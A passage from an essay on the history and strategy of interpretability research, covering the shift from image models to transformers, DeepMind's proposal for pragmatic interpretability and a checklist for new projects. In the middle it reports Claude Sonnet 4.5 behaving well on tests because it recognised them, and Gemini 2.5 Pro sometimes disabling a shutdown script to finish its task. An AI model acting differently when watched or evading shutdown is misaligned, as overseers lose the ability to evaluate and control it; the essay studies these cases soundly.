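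This is only weak evidence against returning to image models, because so few people were working on them. In 2023 Nanda gave image models one post in *200 COP in MI*, his series of open problems for new researchers, and warned that they were outside his expertise. If most researchers study language models, most methods will come from language models. The work on long patch vectors in vision transformers suggests that image models can still be useful for testing whether researchers understand a mechanism.

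### Choosing work by its measured usefulness

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed choosing projects differently, starting from a safety goal. Researchers would then find a "proxy task" on current models that measures progress towards that goal, and try the simplest methods first.

The team gave this advice partly out of regret. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, often judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features. Nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team believes it learned far more from practical tests, such as whether autoencoder features made better detectors.

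*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports pragmatic interpretability with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing tests, but only because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple form of steering.

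In another case, the DeepMind team didn't need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This method still depends on models writing out enough of their reasoning.

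The team expects that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will look fairly similar to current language models. It concedes that people who expect something very different have more reason to study topics that have stayed relevant across architectures, such as superposition.

That example is a problem for the strictest version of the team's rule. If Olah had needed to show practical benefits in 2019, he would probably have had to stop the work that led to the idea of superposition. In 2021 he still knew of no compelling case where someone had improved a network by understanding it. The team also holds projects on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because those models' quirks may not generalise. But the first demonstration of superposition used a toy model, and the work that traced the indirect-object circuit used GPT-2 small.

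A looser version fits the history better. The team also accepts tests of understanding, such as making a prediction that could turn out wrong or finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The work on curve detectors would have passed because of its handwritten circuit. Feature visualisation might have lost some of its prestige sooner, since Borowski and colleagues did not compare it with ordinary photographs until three years after its best-known article.

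One reader of the DeepMind proposal objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that studying a model's internals takes more resources than using methods based only on its behaviour. If researchers judge both by the same practical measure, the work that survives may be whatever scored well, even if it explained little. The DeepMind team agrees that part of the field should do undirected basic science, but thinks too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it.

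Measuring usefulness is a good way to choose between existing tools, especially when one of them requires a lot of resources. It is a worse way to predict which new concepts will matter, because a concept may have no practical use until someone builds a tool around it.

### One case, seen mostly through its survivors

The move from convolutional networks to transformers is a single case with no control group. The research might have looked very different if language models had become powerful first. If another architecture had replaced transformers in 2023, the formulas for attention heads might now belong in the same row of the table as the InceptionV1 catalogue.

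Many of the judgements also come from the people who made the bets. Olah helped develop the ideas, predicted that they would carry over, wrote a funding brief based on them, and worked at Anthropic on the research that tested them. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Anthropic's work often determines what other circuits researchers study. Some ideas may therefore have lasted because influential people kept using them.

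Failed approaches are harder to find. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he had tried to understand networks through topology, the study of shapes under stretching and bending, but this worked only on trivial networks. He later tried compressing their activations into a few dimensions, with little success. Both methods were fairly general, so a full list of abandoned work might make bets on methods look less successful.

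### Questions for a new project

Even with these limits, the history suggests some checks that a researcher could make before committing a year to a project:

1. **What does the method need?** The answer should be concrete, such as gradual inputs, attention heads, a residual stream or a score for the next token. "A neural network" is rarely the full answer.
2. **Does it work on a second architecture?** A small trial on Mamba or a vision transformer can reveal a hidden dependence early. If the trial fails, the reason is useful too.
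3. **What would remain if the network went out of use tomorrow?** A procedure or a tested idea might remain. A list of labels probably would not.
4. **Does it beat a simple method on a task chosen in advance?** For a tool, the comparison might be with a linear probe or a prompt. For an explanation, it might be a prediction that a simpler explanation would get wrong.
5. **When will someone check whether to continue?** The DeepMind team suggests looking for signs of progress after about two weeks of exploration, while allowing longer for work that is inherently slow.

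For an architecture-level project, a rough calculation can also help. Suppose each new generation of models has a probability q of keeping whatever the tool depends on, and that once a generation drops it, later ones don't bring it back. The expected number of later generations on which the tool works is

q + q² + q³ + … = q / (1 − q)

If the tool takes 12 months to build and saves 2 months of work per generation, it has to work on six later generations to recover the time spent building it. The expected number is nine if q is 0.9, which saves 18 months, but only four if q is 0.8, which saves 8. A modest change in how long people expect an architecture to last can therefore change whether the tool is worth building.
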